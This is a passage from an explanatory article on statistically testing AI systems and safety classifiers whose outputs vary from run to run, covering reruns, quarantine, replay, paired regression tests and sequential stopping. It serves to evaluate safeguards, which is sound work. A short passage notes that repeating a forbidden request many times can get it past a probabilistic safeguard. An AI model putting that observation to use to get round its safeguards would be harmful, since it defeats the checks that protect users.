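|---|---|---|
| No usable response, because of a timeout, a server error or a crash | Harness or servers | Run the item again, and report how often this happened |
| A different grade when the judge rereads the same saved answer | Judge | Correct the grading instructions and regrade |
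| A refusal from a classifier, an answer it cut off, or a switch to a fallback model | Safety layer | Keep the result |
| A complete answer from the main model that breaks the rule | Model, and any safety layer that let it through | Keep the result |

Some failures belong in more than one row. If the harness leaves a refused turn in the conversation and further refusals follow, the safety layer appears to be at fault in the records, although the harness caused the problem. Ma and colleagues likewise warn that a formatting error in the shell can produce a wrong prompt and then a bad answer from the model.

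Discarding runs that hit harness faults can also bias a score. Suppose a model violates policy in 20% of its long answers and 5% of its short ones, and 20 of 100 answers are long. The true rate is 8%. If half of the long answers time out and the tester drops them, the expected measured rate falls to 6.7%.

Even in conventional software, the product itself can be flaky. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* draws on interviews with 14 practitioners. Eleven blamed flakiness on outside factors such as hardware, and only three on the code under test. One of the three said that a company with a flaky product ships code that "breaks one out of three times".

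### Reruns

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, reruns a failed test up to five times. If any attempt succeeds, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build pass. Rerunning works well for harness faults. If a container crashes in 5% of runs and the crashes are independent, three attempts will all crash in only one of 8,000 cases.

The same rule hides a fault in the model's behaviour. The table shows how often a test on a single prompt would fail, depending on how often the model violates policy on that prompt, assuming that runs are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

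| Rule | True rate 1% | True rate 10% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Pass if any of three runs passes | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Fail if at least two of three runs fail | 0.03% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Fail if any of three runs fails | 3% | 27% | 87.5% |

If each of 1,000 prompts produces a violation 10% of the time, running each prompt once would find about 100 violations. "Pass if any of three passes" would find about one, and Chromium's rule, which allows up to six attempts, would almost certainly find none. Users would still get a forbidden answer 10% of the time. A majority vote would also undercount violations, but by less.

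The rule "fail if any of three fails" is better at finding violations, but its result depends on the number of runs. With 22 runs instead of three, the prompt with a 10% violation rate would fail 90% of the time. The rule also multiplies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, a model that never violates policy will fail on about 3% of prompts.

Testers can avoid these problems by running every item the same number of times and reporting all the results. If 300 of 3,000 runs violate policy, the estimated violation rate is 10%. Rerunning only the failures biases the estimate, because lucky passes are never checked again. Bhardwaj also proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide.

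A test of behaviour should include retries in one case, when the product itself tries again after a refusal. Users then see the result of the second attempt, so the tester should score that result.

One of the interviewed practitioners wants every new test to run a thousand times and pass every time before it joins the suite. A thousand runs would also be useful for testing a model, but requiring a pass every time would not, since the purpose would be to learn the model's normal failure rate. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so a thousand runs of one such task would cost $5,000 to $15,000.

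### Quarantine

Engineers quarantine a flaky test by removing it from the set that can block a release. Four of the 14 practitioners described doing this, and another four described deleting flaky tests.

A safety classifier's verdicts are unstable mostly on borderline items. A company's policy on where to set the threshold also matters mainly for these items, because almost any reasonable threshold gives the same verdict on a clear case.

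In an invented example, a classifier never flags 90 of 100 harmless security questions and flags each of the other ten in half of all runs, so its false-positive rate is 5%. The company quarantines the ten because their verdicts keep changing. A new version of the classifier then flags all ten every time, which doubles the rate to 10%. Neither version flags any of the remaining 90 questions, so the test is now fully repeatable but cannot detect the change. The ten quarantined questions would have revealed it if the company had kept them as canaries.

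In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an idea of which items a team might lose. They reworded each of a set of language model answers several times without changing its meaning, then had six open safety classifiers score every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The table shows how often at least one rewording changed the verdict.

| Score of the original answer | Answers whose verdict changed, lowest to highest of the six classifiers |
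|---|---|
| 0.75 or more (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
| 0.25 or less (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |

A team that quarantined every answer with an unstable verdict would keep nearly all the clearly safe ones and lose a large part of the rest. Quarantine based on plain reruns would remove fewer items than quarantine based on rewording, because a rerun doesn't change the input. The high figures in the last row are surprising for answers that a classifier scored with confidence. Some are round numbers, such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few answers scored that low.

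Quarantine makes sense for an item with a fault in the harness, such as ambiguous instructions or a grader that rejects correct answers. The team can put the item back after fixing the fault.

### Real faults lost as flakes in Chromium

One practitioner's team had tests that failed intermittently because of memory problems. The team did not learn that the problems were real until a customer complained, and the practitioner then reproduced the fault by running the test many times. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, measured how often a large project could miss real faults in this way. Over nine months in 2022, they collected the results of about 210,000 tests across 10,000 consecutive Chromium builds. They counted a failure as real if the test also failed on every rerun.

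Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a real fault at least once, 897 (38%) were flaky in some other build. Real faults appeared in 2,415 builds, and in 1,766 of these (73%), every test that revealed a fault had also been flaky at another time. If Chromium had ignored all tests with any record of flakiness, it would have had no warning of the faults in those 1,766 builds.

The researchers also trained a common type of tool that predicts which tests are flaky from the words in their code. They used the first 8,000 builds for training and tried the tool on the failures in the last 2,000. Of the failures it labelled flaky, 99.2% were flaky. But it also labelled 76% of the real failures flaky (1,768 of 2,320).

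Both figures can be true because real failures were so rare that a tool that labelled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time. A team that uses software to dismiss noisy failures in an AI evaluation should therefore check what share of the real failures the software dismisses, as well as how often its label is correct.

When trained on individual failures instead of on tests, the tool dismissed fewer real failures as flaky, down to 20%. But it then labelled about 19,000 flaky failures as real, roughly ten for each real failure it found.

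The loss of real faults is probably larger than these figures show. A test that fails in one run out of ten because of a real bug would nearly always pass on a rerun, so Haben and colleagues would have counted its failures as flaky. Many policy violations by language models are also intermittent.

### Testing parts separately

Some practices carry over almost unchanged because much of an AI system is conventional code. Ma and colleagues recommend ordinary tests for the shell, including tests of how it reads responses, retries requests and handles errors. One interviewed practitioner's team checks that all the services a test depends on are running before starting the test, and an AI harness can do the same.

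Engineers often replace an unpredictable part with a stub, a stand-in that returns a fixed response. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends doing this with the language model, so that developers can repeat tests of the parts around it quickly and under the same conditions. They can also stub the safety layer. For instance, a developer could write stubs that return:

- a refusal with a success code and no text
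- an answer that breaks off after one word
- an answer from a fallback model

The developer then checks that the harness records each one correctly. This check doesn't need a prompt that triggers a real classifier, and it gives the same result every time. The first stub would have exposed the fault in MemClaw's ranking, where judges graded four of Fable's refusals as blank answers. But a stub can't show how often the real safety layer refuses, or whether those refusals are correct.

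Stubbing too much makes a test useless. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records every model call, tool call and choice of next step an agent makes. Developers can later replay the run with some of these live and the rest supplied from the record. The researchers tried it on six invented incidents. In one, a user wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000.

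For each incident, the researchers tested the faulty tool, a corrected tool, and the corrected tool with a harmless edit. With every part stubbed, all three versions failed the test, because it returned the recorded sale whatever the new code did. With the tool live, the faulty version failed and the other two passed in all six incidents.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as reversing a comparison. The tests with a live tool caught 51, including every change that let the recorded unsafe action through, while the fully stubbed tests caught none. Another 110 changes made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. Each recording tests only one input, so wider coverage requires more recordings. The models in these incidents were also simulated, so the experiment shows that the method works but not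 how well it would reproduce failures with a real model.

The same principle applies to a safety layer. To test a new classifier, a company should run it live on recorded model answers.

### Replaying stored transcripts through a new classifier

When a company replaces a classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations. The texts are fixed, so sampling by the main model can't cause any difference in the verdicts. The same was true when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old texts with Perspective. People can then read the texts on which the two classifiers disagree and decide which classifier was right. The company also avoids the cost of generating new answers with the main model.

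Replay becomes unreliable once the new classifier's verdict differs from the recorded one. Suppose a stored conversation has ten turns and the new classifier blocks the third. In real use the person might reword the question, give up or get an answer from a fallback model. The recorded turns from the fourth onwards would never have happened in that form, so any flags on them are meaningless. If instead the old classifier blocked the third turn and the conversation ended there, the record can't show what the main model would have said under a more lenient classifier.

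Replays fail more often as conversations get longer. If the two classifiers disagree on 1% of turns, independently, about 90% of ten-turn conversations replay correctly to the end. For agent tasks with 100 checked steps, the figure is about 37%. An agent may also respond to a block by trying something else, which leads to actions that aren't in the record.

Chronicle catches some of these cases. It stops with an error if the new run calls a stubbed part more or fewer times than the recorded run did, but it misses a change in the order of calls if the number of calls to each part stays the same. For a conversation, the company can use the record until the new run first differs from it, then run everything live from there. This brings back the random variation, so the company needs several live runs for each conversation.

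Replay also can't show how a classifier will work with a new main model, which will write different answers, so the company needs fresh transcripts. Outside testers usually can't replay transcripts through a hosted classifier without also running the main model. They can resend the user's side of a conversation, but the model's side will change.

### Tests of properties and relations

Many conventional tests compare an output with the one correct answer. A language model can give many acceptable answers to the same question, so testers need other checks. A property test checks a rule that every output should obey, whatever its wording. For example, an agent must never delete files outside its own folder, and an app must always name the model that answered. Property tests carry over well, but one pass shows only that the system obeyed the rule in that run.

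A metamorphic test checks a relation between the outputs for two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to either. For a safety classifier, an obvious relation is that rewording a text without changing its meaning should not change the verdict. Pinneri and Louizos describe a classifier that broke this relation. It scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98, which is safe, but scored "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, which is unsafe.

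Deciding whether two texts mean the same thing requires judgement. In that study, a small language model wrote the rewordings and also checked that they were equivalent to the originals. When the model called two sentences from a standard set of pairs highly similar, it was right just over 90% of the time. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been correct, because the rewording had changed the meaning.

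The relation also needs adjusting when the system is random. If a system flags a question in 10% of runs and flags its rewording equally often, single runs of the two will disagree 18% of the time by chance alone. The tester should run each version many times and compare the two rates.

A system can satisfy a relation and still be bad. For example, a classifier that never flags anything gives the same verdict on every rewording. When Pinneri and Louizos trained classifiers for consistency, one method came close to this. It produced some of the lowest rates of changed verdicts by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Another method improved accuracy on average but left more changed verdicts.

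*Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found a more extreme case among models that answer questions about medical images. One model changed its answer in only 1.5% of cases when the researchers reworded the question, the lowest rate in the study. But 98.5% of its cases fell into the "Dangerous" category, meaning that its answers were consistent but not based on the image. Consistency tests therefore need to run alongside accuracy tests. For a safety classifier, that means including some pairs of texts that should get different verdicts.

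### The dispute over deterministic testing

Testers who run their own models can remove much of the variation with deterministic serving, though this makes the models somewhat slower. People disagree about whether testers should do this.

The case for determinism is strongest for finding the cause of a fault. An engineer who can reproduce a failure exactly can change one thing at a time until it disappears. Suppose a company lowers a classifier's threshold and wants to see which verdicts change on 1,000 prompts. If sampling alone flips 50 verdicts between runs, eight changes caused by the new threshold would be hard to find among them. With deterministic serving, the model writes the same answers both times and only those eight verdicts change. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* calls determinism "increasingly critical" for evaluations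 that use a language model as the judge.

This advantage is much smaller when the company replaces the main model. Nearly every answer will then differ in wording, and deterministic serving doesn't help the tester work out which differences matter.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues mainly against greedy decoding, for the same reason as Beyer and colleagues. One fixed answer is weak evidence about the sampled answers that users get. If the greedy answer to a prompt is safe, the test records no risk, even if 1% of sampled answers are harmful. Someone who samples 16 answers to that prompt has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

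The paper gives figures for seven models. One, a version of DeepSeek-R1, gave a harmful answer to 3% of hostile prompts under greedy decoding, but for 28% of prompts at least one of eight sampled answers was harmful. This comparison exaggerates the effect of greedy decoding because it also compares one attempt with eight. A single sampled answer would be harmful between 4% and 28% of the time, depending on how the risk is spread over the prompts. At the lower end, the greedy test would understate the risk only slightly. The paper also describes these results as simulations, so they are better used as an illustration than as a measurement.

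A second objection is that making an error repeatable does not correct it. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* argues that people are less likely to notice a mistake when it is the same on every run, and can come to see it as normal behaviour.

The essay also argues that predictable safeguards may be easier to exploit, since a method that works every time is more useful to an attacker than one that works occasionally. This is plausible, but randomness also helps people who keep repeating a request. If a safeguard lets a forbidden request through in 10% of attempts, someone who sends it 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, whereas a deterministic safeguard that blocks the request will block it all 22 times.

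For the most part, supporters of determinism are thinking of engineers who need to explain a particular failure or check the effect of a change, while critics are thinking of evaluators who want to know how often users will encounter a failure. Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing, and the essay accepts its value for audits.

Testers can get most of the benefits of both varied and reproducible answers by fixing the random seed for each request while leaving sampling on. LMSYS added this option to SGLang, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes the result as "multiple diverse but reproducible responses". vLLM's *Batch Invariance* gives an example request with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. A tester could send each prompt with 100 different seeds to estimate the failure rate. If the answer with seed 37 violates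 policy, an engineer can reproduce it exactly and look for the cause.

The tester should use new seeds when measuring the rate again, because if a team keeps fixing failures it found with the same 100 seeds, the score on those seeds may improve more than the system does. Customers of a hosted service can use this method only if the provider offers seeds and deterministic serving. Even then, the method reproduces the whole system's behaviour only if the safety classifiers are also deterministic.

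## Regression tests that compare failure rates

In a conventional regression test, an engineer checks whether each item still passes. If an AI system fails only on some runs, a single pass or failure is weak evidence, so the engineer should instead check whether the failure rate has risen by more than the company accepts.

### False alarms and missed regressions

Suppose version A of a system gives forbidden answers in 1% of runs, and the company wants to know whether version B does so more often. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the tester keeps unless the results would be very unlikely if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that B fails no more often than A.

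A test can report a rise in the failure rate that didn't happen, which is a false alarm, or fail to detect a real rise, which is a missed regression. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. A test with 80% power to detect a rise of a given size misses such a rise one time in five.

Failing to find a rise in the failure rate doesn't show that there was none. Suppose the company runs each version 300 times, and version A fails three times and version B six. The difference is one percentage point and its standard error is about the same, so it could easily be chance. But 300 runs per version give only about a 26% chance of detecting a true rise from 1% to 2%, even if the test looks only for rises. If the company released every version that showed no significant rise, it could get more releases approved by running fewer tests.

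A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version isn't unacceptably worse. The company chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest rise in the failure rate it will accept, such as one percentage point. The null hypothesis is that B's failure rate exceeds A's by at least that margin, and the company releases B only if the results reject this hypothesis. In the example, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rise is 1 + 1.645 × 0.99 = 2.6 points, so B doesn't pass. The 5% significance level now limits the chance of releasing a version that is worse by the full margin.

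Showing non-inferiority takes more data. If both versions really fail 1% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the company needs about 1,200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of approving B. With a margin of half a percentage point, it needs about 4,900 of each.

### How many runs a test needs

A system can pass every run of a test and still have a nonzero failure rate. If it fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n runs with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

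If one of the 3,000 runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 0.16%, and the tester would need about 4,700 runs with only that one failure to bring it back below 0.1%. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A tester who wants a good system to pass therefore has to plan for more runs than the minimum.

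To compare two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs each version needs is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here z₁ depends on the accepted false-alarm rate and z₂ on the power. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The table assumes independent runs, each on a different prompt.

| Rise to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
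| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 10% to 11% | about 14,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

These figures are for a two-sided test, which also checks for a fall in the failure rate. A one-sided test, like the one Bhardwaj uses for regressions, checks only for a rise and needs about 1,800 runs per version to detect one from 1% to 2%.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

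A tester who can afford 1,000 runs could try 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts as a random sample from all those the tester might have used. If the test has n prompts and runs each one k times, the variance of the measured rate is

(between-prompt variance)/n + (within-prompt variance)/(nk).

This is the same split between questions and runs that Wang later used.

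Suppose 5% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the true failure rate is 2.5%. The between-prompt variance is then 0.0119, and the within-prompt variance is 0.0125.

| How the tester spends 1,000 runs | Standard error of the rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, once each | 0.49 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 times each | 1.15 points |
| 10 prompts, 100 times each | 3.46 points |

For a fixed number of runs, more prompts always give a more precise estimate of the overall rate. Repeats make sense when new prompts are expensive, for instance because an expert has to write and check them. The best number of repeats is about

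k = √[(within-prompt variance × cost of a prompt) / (between-prompt variance × cost of a run)].

In this example, if a prompt costs $10 and a run costs 10 cents, the tester should run each prompt about ten times. If a run also costs $10, one run per prompt is best.

Repeats have diminishing returns. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, running each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between questions remains.

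A company may want to know only whether B is worse on one fixed set of prompts. The between-prompt variance then drops out, and 1,000 runs spread evenly over the set give a standard error of 0.35 points, regardless of how many prompts it contains. But the result applies only to those prompts. If they all reflect one team's idea of a security question, the test could miss a large rise in failures on other teams' questions.

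The tester needs a pilot with repeated runs of each item to estimate the two variances. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that a single run per item can't separate run-to-run noise from a model's particular weakness on that item. It recommends using the pilot to calculate how precise different designs would be before choosing one. The same method can also measure variation from the judge, and it may show that adding prompts would help little because most of the variation comes from grading.

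Each repeat must also be a new run of the model. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store the response to a prompt and return it when the same prompt arrives. Ten identical answers might then come from a single run.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce variation, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, the model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it answers each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the run-to-run variance but triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce between-question variance. In his second example, where the probabilities range from one third to 1, lowering the temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

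### Related prompts and paired comparisons

Test prompts often come in groups, such as ten rewordings of one question. If the system fails on one, it will probably fail on the others, so the ten carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. A clustered standard error accounts for this by including a term for each pair of prompts in a group, which is one result's deviation from the average multiplied by the other's. If prompts in a group tend to fail together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

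Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 questions about 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM | 250 questions in ten languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

DROP's questions were about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. Repeated runs of the same prompt also form a group. In the earlier example, treating ten runs of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent results would give a standard error of 0.49 points, less than half the true figure of 1.15.

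Groups reduce a test's precision, but testing both versions on the same prompts usually increases it. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, A fails on 20, B fails on 32, and both fail on 15. If the tester ignores the overlap, the difference of 1.2 percentage points has a standard error of 0.71 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time.

A paired comparison uses the difference between the two versions on each prompt. The 15 shared failures cancel out, leaving five prompts on which only A failed and 17 on which only B did. If the versions were equally good, each of these 22 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur only 1.7% of the time. Pairing also reduces the standard error to 0.47 points without any extra runs.

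Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores reduces the variance of their difference by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but by his own formula it falls by half, to 1/12. Detecting a three-point difference with 80% power would then take about 730 questions, not the 969 he gives. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is therefore a little more cautious than that example requires.

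Pairing removes only the variation in prompt difficulty that both versions share. Each version's results still vary randomly from run to run, and reducing that variation takes more repeats or more prompts.

### Testing many categories at once

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends measuring both harm and over-refusal. A new classifier could halve the harm rate and double the over-refusal rate, so a regression test needs a separate margin for each.

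If a company tests 20 independent categories with a 5% false-alarm rate in each, an unchanged system has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to bring this back to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, only the first counts as a regression, because 0.004 is above 5%/19, or 0.0026.

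The correction makes real regressions harder to detect. At the strictest of these thresholds, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 4,400 runs per version instead of 2,300.

Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If B has to pass in all 20 categories, the company can run each test at the 5% level without correction, and the chance of releasing a version that is too much worse in any one category stays at or below 5%. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a version as good as the old one in every category has only about a 1% chance of passing them all. To raise that chance, the company has to run larger tests, combine categories or accept wider margins for the less serious ones.

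### Setting a fixed bound

Automated tests often compare a score with a fixed bound instead of with another version's score. Developers often choose such bounds by trial and error, but *FLEX* (Dutta, Shi and Misailovic, 2021) describes a tool that chooses the bound from data. The tool runs the test many times and fits a statistical model to the most extreme results. The developer chooses how rarely the test should fail by chance, and the tool sets the bound accordingly. In a trial on 35 tests, it proposed fixes for 28.

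This method controls false failures but not missed regressions. Suppose a model's error on a test averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a bound of 6% gives a false failure in 2.3% of runs, and a bound of 7% almost never does. If the average error then rises to 6%, the 6% bound catches the change in half of runs and the 7% bound in only 2.3%. A developer should therefore calculate what each bound would miss before choosing one. Averaging several runs allows a strict bound with few false failures, because averages vary less than single results.

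### Stopping a test early

With an ordinary significance test, stopping as soon as the answer looks clear causes extra false alarms. If a tester checks for significance after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 14%.

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a check after every run. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, such as 1% and 3%, and keeps a running total. Each result adds the logarithm of its probability at the unacceptable rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

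- a failure adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10
- a pass adds ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020

With both error rates set at 5%, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05) = ±2.94. The tester rejects the system if the total reaches the upper limit and accepts it if the total reaches the lower one.

| Results so far | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 145 passes, no failures | −2.96 | Accept |
| 17 passes, 3 failures | 2.95 | Reject |
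| 18 passes, 3 failures | 2.93 | Continue |
| 199 passes, 1 failure | −2.96 | Accept |

Three failures within the first 20 runs are enough to reject the system, and each failure offsets about 54 passes. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 290 runs on average if the true rate is 1% and about 200 if it is 3%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes about 500. A sequential test can still take more than 500 runs, especially if the true rate is close to 2%. A system with that rate could be either accepted or rejected.

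The test compares one system's failure rate with two chosen rates, not with another version's rate. If the 1% came from three failures in 300 runs of version A, A's true rate could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. A tester could then reject B for a failure rate no higher than A's. The runs must also be independent and in random order, because a cluster of hard prompts at the start could end the test before it reaches the others.

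### What AgentAssay saved

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, published in March 2026, combines these methods in software that works with a standard Python testing tool. In one of his examples, an agent must succeed in at least 85% of runs to pass, and it succeeds in 90%. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100 because the 95% confidence interval still includes rates below 85%, but the agent passes after 200 runs.

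When comparing versions, AgentAssay reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum. It reports a pass only if the difference isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect one. Without the power requirement, a small test would pass almost anything.

Bhardwaj compared a fixed test of 100 runs with the SPRT on four models and three kinds of agent task. The SPRT needed 22 runs, 78% fewer, and the average cost of a check fell from 29 cents to 6 cents. But every agent passed every run, so this was close to a best case, like the 145 clean runs above. Bhardwaj's formulas predict a smaller reduction for agents that sometimes fail. For a test designed to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one, they predict 52% fewer runs if the agent is still at 90% and 69% fewer if it has fallen to 80%.

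AgentAssay also compares "behavioural fingerprints", sets of numbers that describe how an agent worked, such as the tools it used and the length of its output. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected changes with 86% power while pass-or-fail tests detected none. The success rate never changed, so pass-or-fail tests couldn't have detected a difference. Experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation, so the 86% doesn't show how often fingerprints would catch a change that affects users.

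The largest saving the paper claims is 100%, which comes from analysing stored records without running the agent. This can check whether old runs broke a rule. But as Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new version has no stored runs, so testing it for a regression still requires live ones.

### Guidance on running and reporting

Recent guidance favours repeated runs but differs on how firmly to require them. According to Princeton University's comment, NIST's draft guide treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times, want repetition to be a basic requirement. Choosing the number of runs from the two variances, as Miller does, seems better than a fixed rule, since five runs can show that a system is generally inconsistent but will often miss a rare failure.

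*Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) lists low run-to-run variance as one mark of a good evaluation. Martin traces high variance to ambiguous tasks, graders that give different verdicts on identical output, and files left over from earlier trials. These are worth fixing, but a safety test's results can also vary because the deployed system does, and testers should keep that variation.

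Martin also wants the best model to score well below 100%, whereas Anthropic's earlier guidance is that a regression suite should pass almost every time. Both are reasonable for their purposes, since measuring improvement requires tasks that the model can't yet do, while regressions are easier to detect when the failure rate starts low. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes less than a sixth as many runs as detecting a rise from 10% to 11%.

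Even a statistically significant rise in the failure rate may not come from the new version. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the test machines alone can change scores by more than the few points that often separate leading models. Doing more runs on the same machines doesn't remove this effect. Testers should therefore give both versions the same resources and mix their runs in random order, so that a slow server affects both equally.

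Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) explains that the company uses "safer than its predecessor" to mean that a model scored better on a set of evaluations. Readers can judge such a claim only if they know how uncertain the difference in scores is. Miller recommends publishing the number of prompts and groups, the standard error, the paired difference and the correlation between the two models' scores. The NIST draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual items as well as totals. The Princeton researchers would add how much results on each task varied between runs, the worst outcomes and the range of severity.

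A regression report should also state the margin, the planned number of runs and the stopping rule, all fixed before the test starts. Otherwise a company could choose a margin after seeing the results, so that its new version passes. The report should include a record of the system's configuration, any correction for judge errors and the rule for scoring rerouted tasks.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes that readers of any safety evaluation ask what it measured and what claims that supports. If version B passes a non-inferiority test on harmless security questions sent through the API, the company can conclude that B's false positives on such API requests haven't risen by more than the margin, but not that B is safer.

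### Whether companies can afford these tests

Bhardwaj calculates that a regression check that runs 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. A team that changes its agent several times a day couldn't run this check after every change.

The cost depends mainly on the length of the task. Bhardwaj's experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents a run. At that price, the 4,600 runs needed to detect a rise from 1% to 2% would cost about $140. Many tests of refusals and false positives use similarly short prompts, so the objection is weak for them.

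Cost is a much stronger objection to these tests when the tasks are long agent tasks. At $10 a run, a budget of $5,000 pays for 250 runs of each version, which is enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to about 5%, but not to 2%. A company can reduce the number of new runs it needs by testing both versions on the same prompts, stopping early, and reusing stored runs of the old version if nothing else in the system has changed. It can also run a small test after every change and a large one before each release.

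Small tests are often enough early in development. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes tend to have large effects. Fifty runs per version can detect a rise in failures from 5% to about 25%. For a mature product, a test of that size can detect a large rise in failures but can't show that a new version is as safe as the old one.

### Harms too grave for an acceptable rate

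Some failures are so serious that no rate seems acceptable. If a system gives someone real help with a biological weapon, refusing 9,999 similar requests doesn't make up for it. In a related point about averages, the Princeton researchers say that a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that often fails in harmless ways.

A measured failure rate also depends on the prompts. Someone trying to cause harm will look for the request that works, so the average over a fixed set may reveal little about the risk, however many times the set is run. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

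These objections are right about the decision rule. For the gravest harms, one confirmed failure should stop a release, and requiring three would be indefensible. The company should also look for the worst case and assess what the model could do without its safeguards.

But a rule that allows no failures still requires calculating how much a clean test proves. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing all 300 runs of a test. Even after 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million clean runs. For harms this serious, a company therefore can't justify release with a clean test alone.
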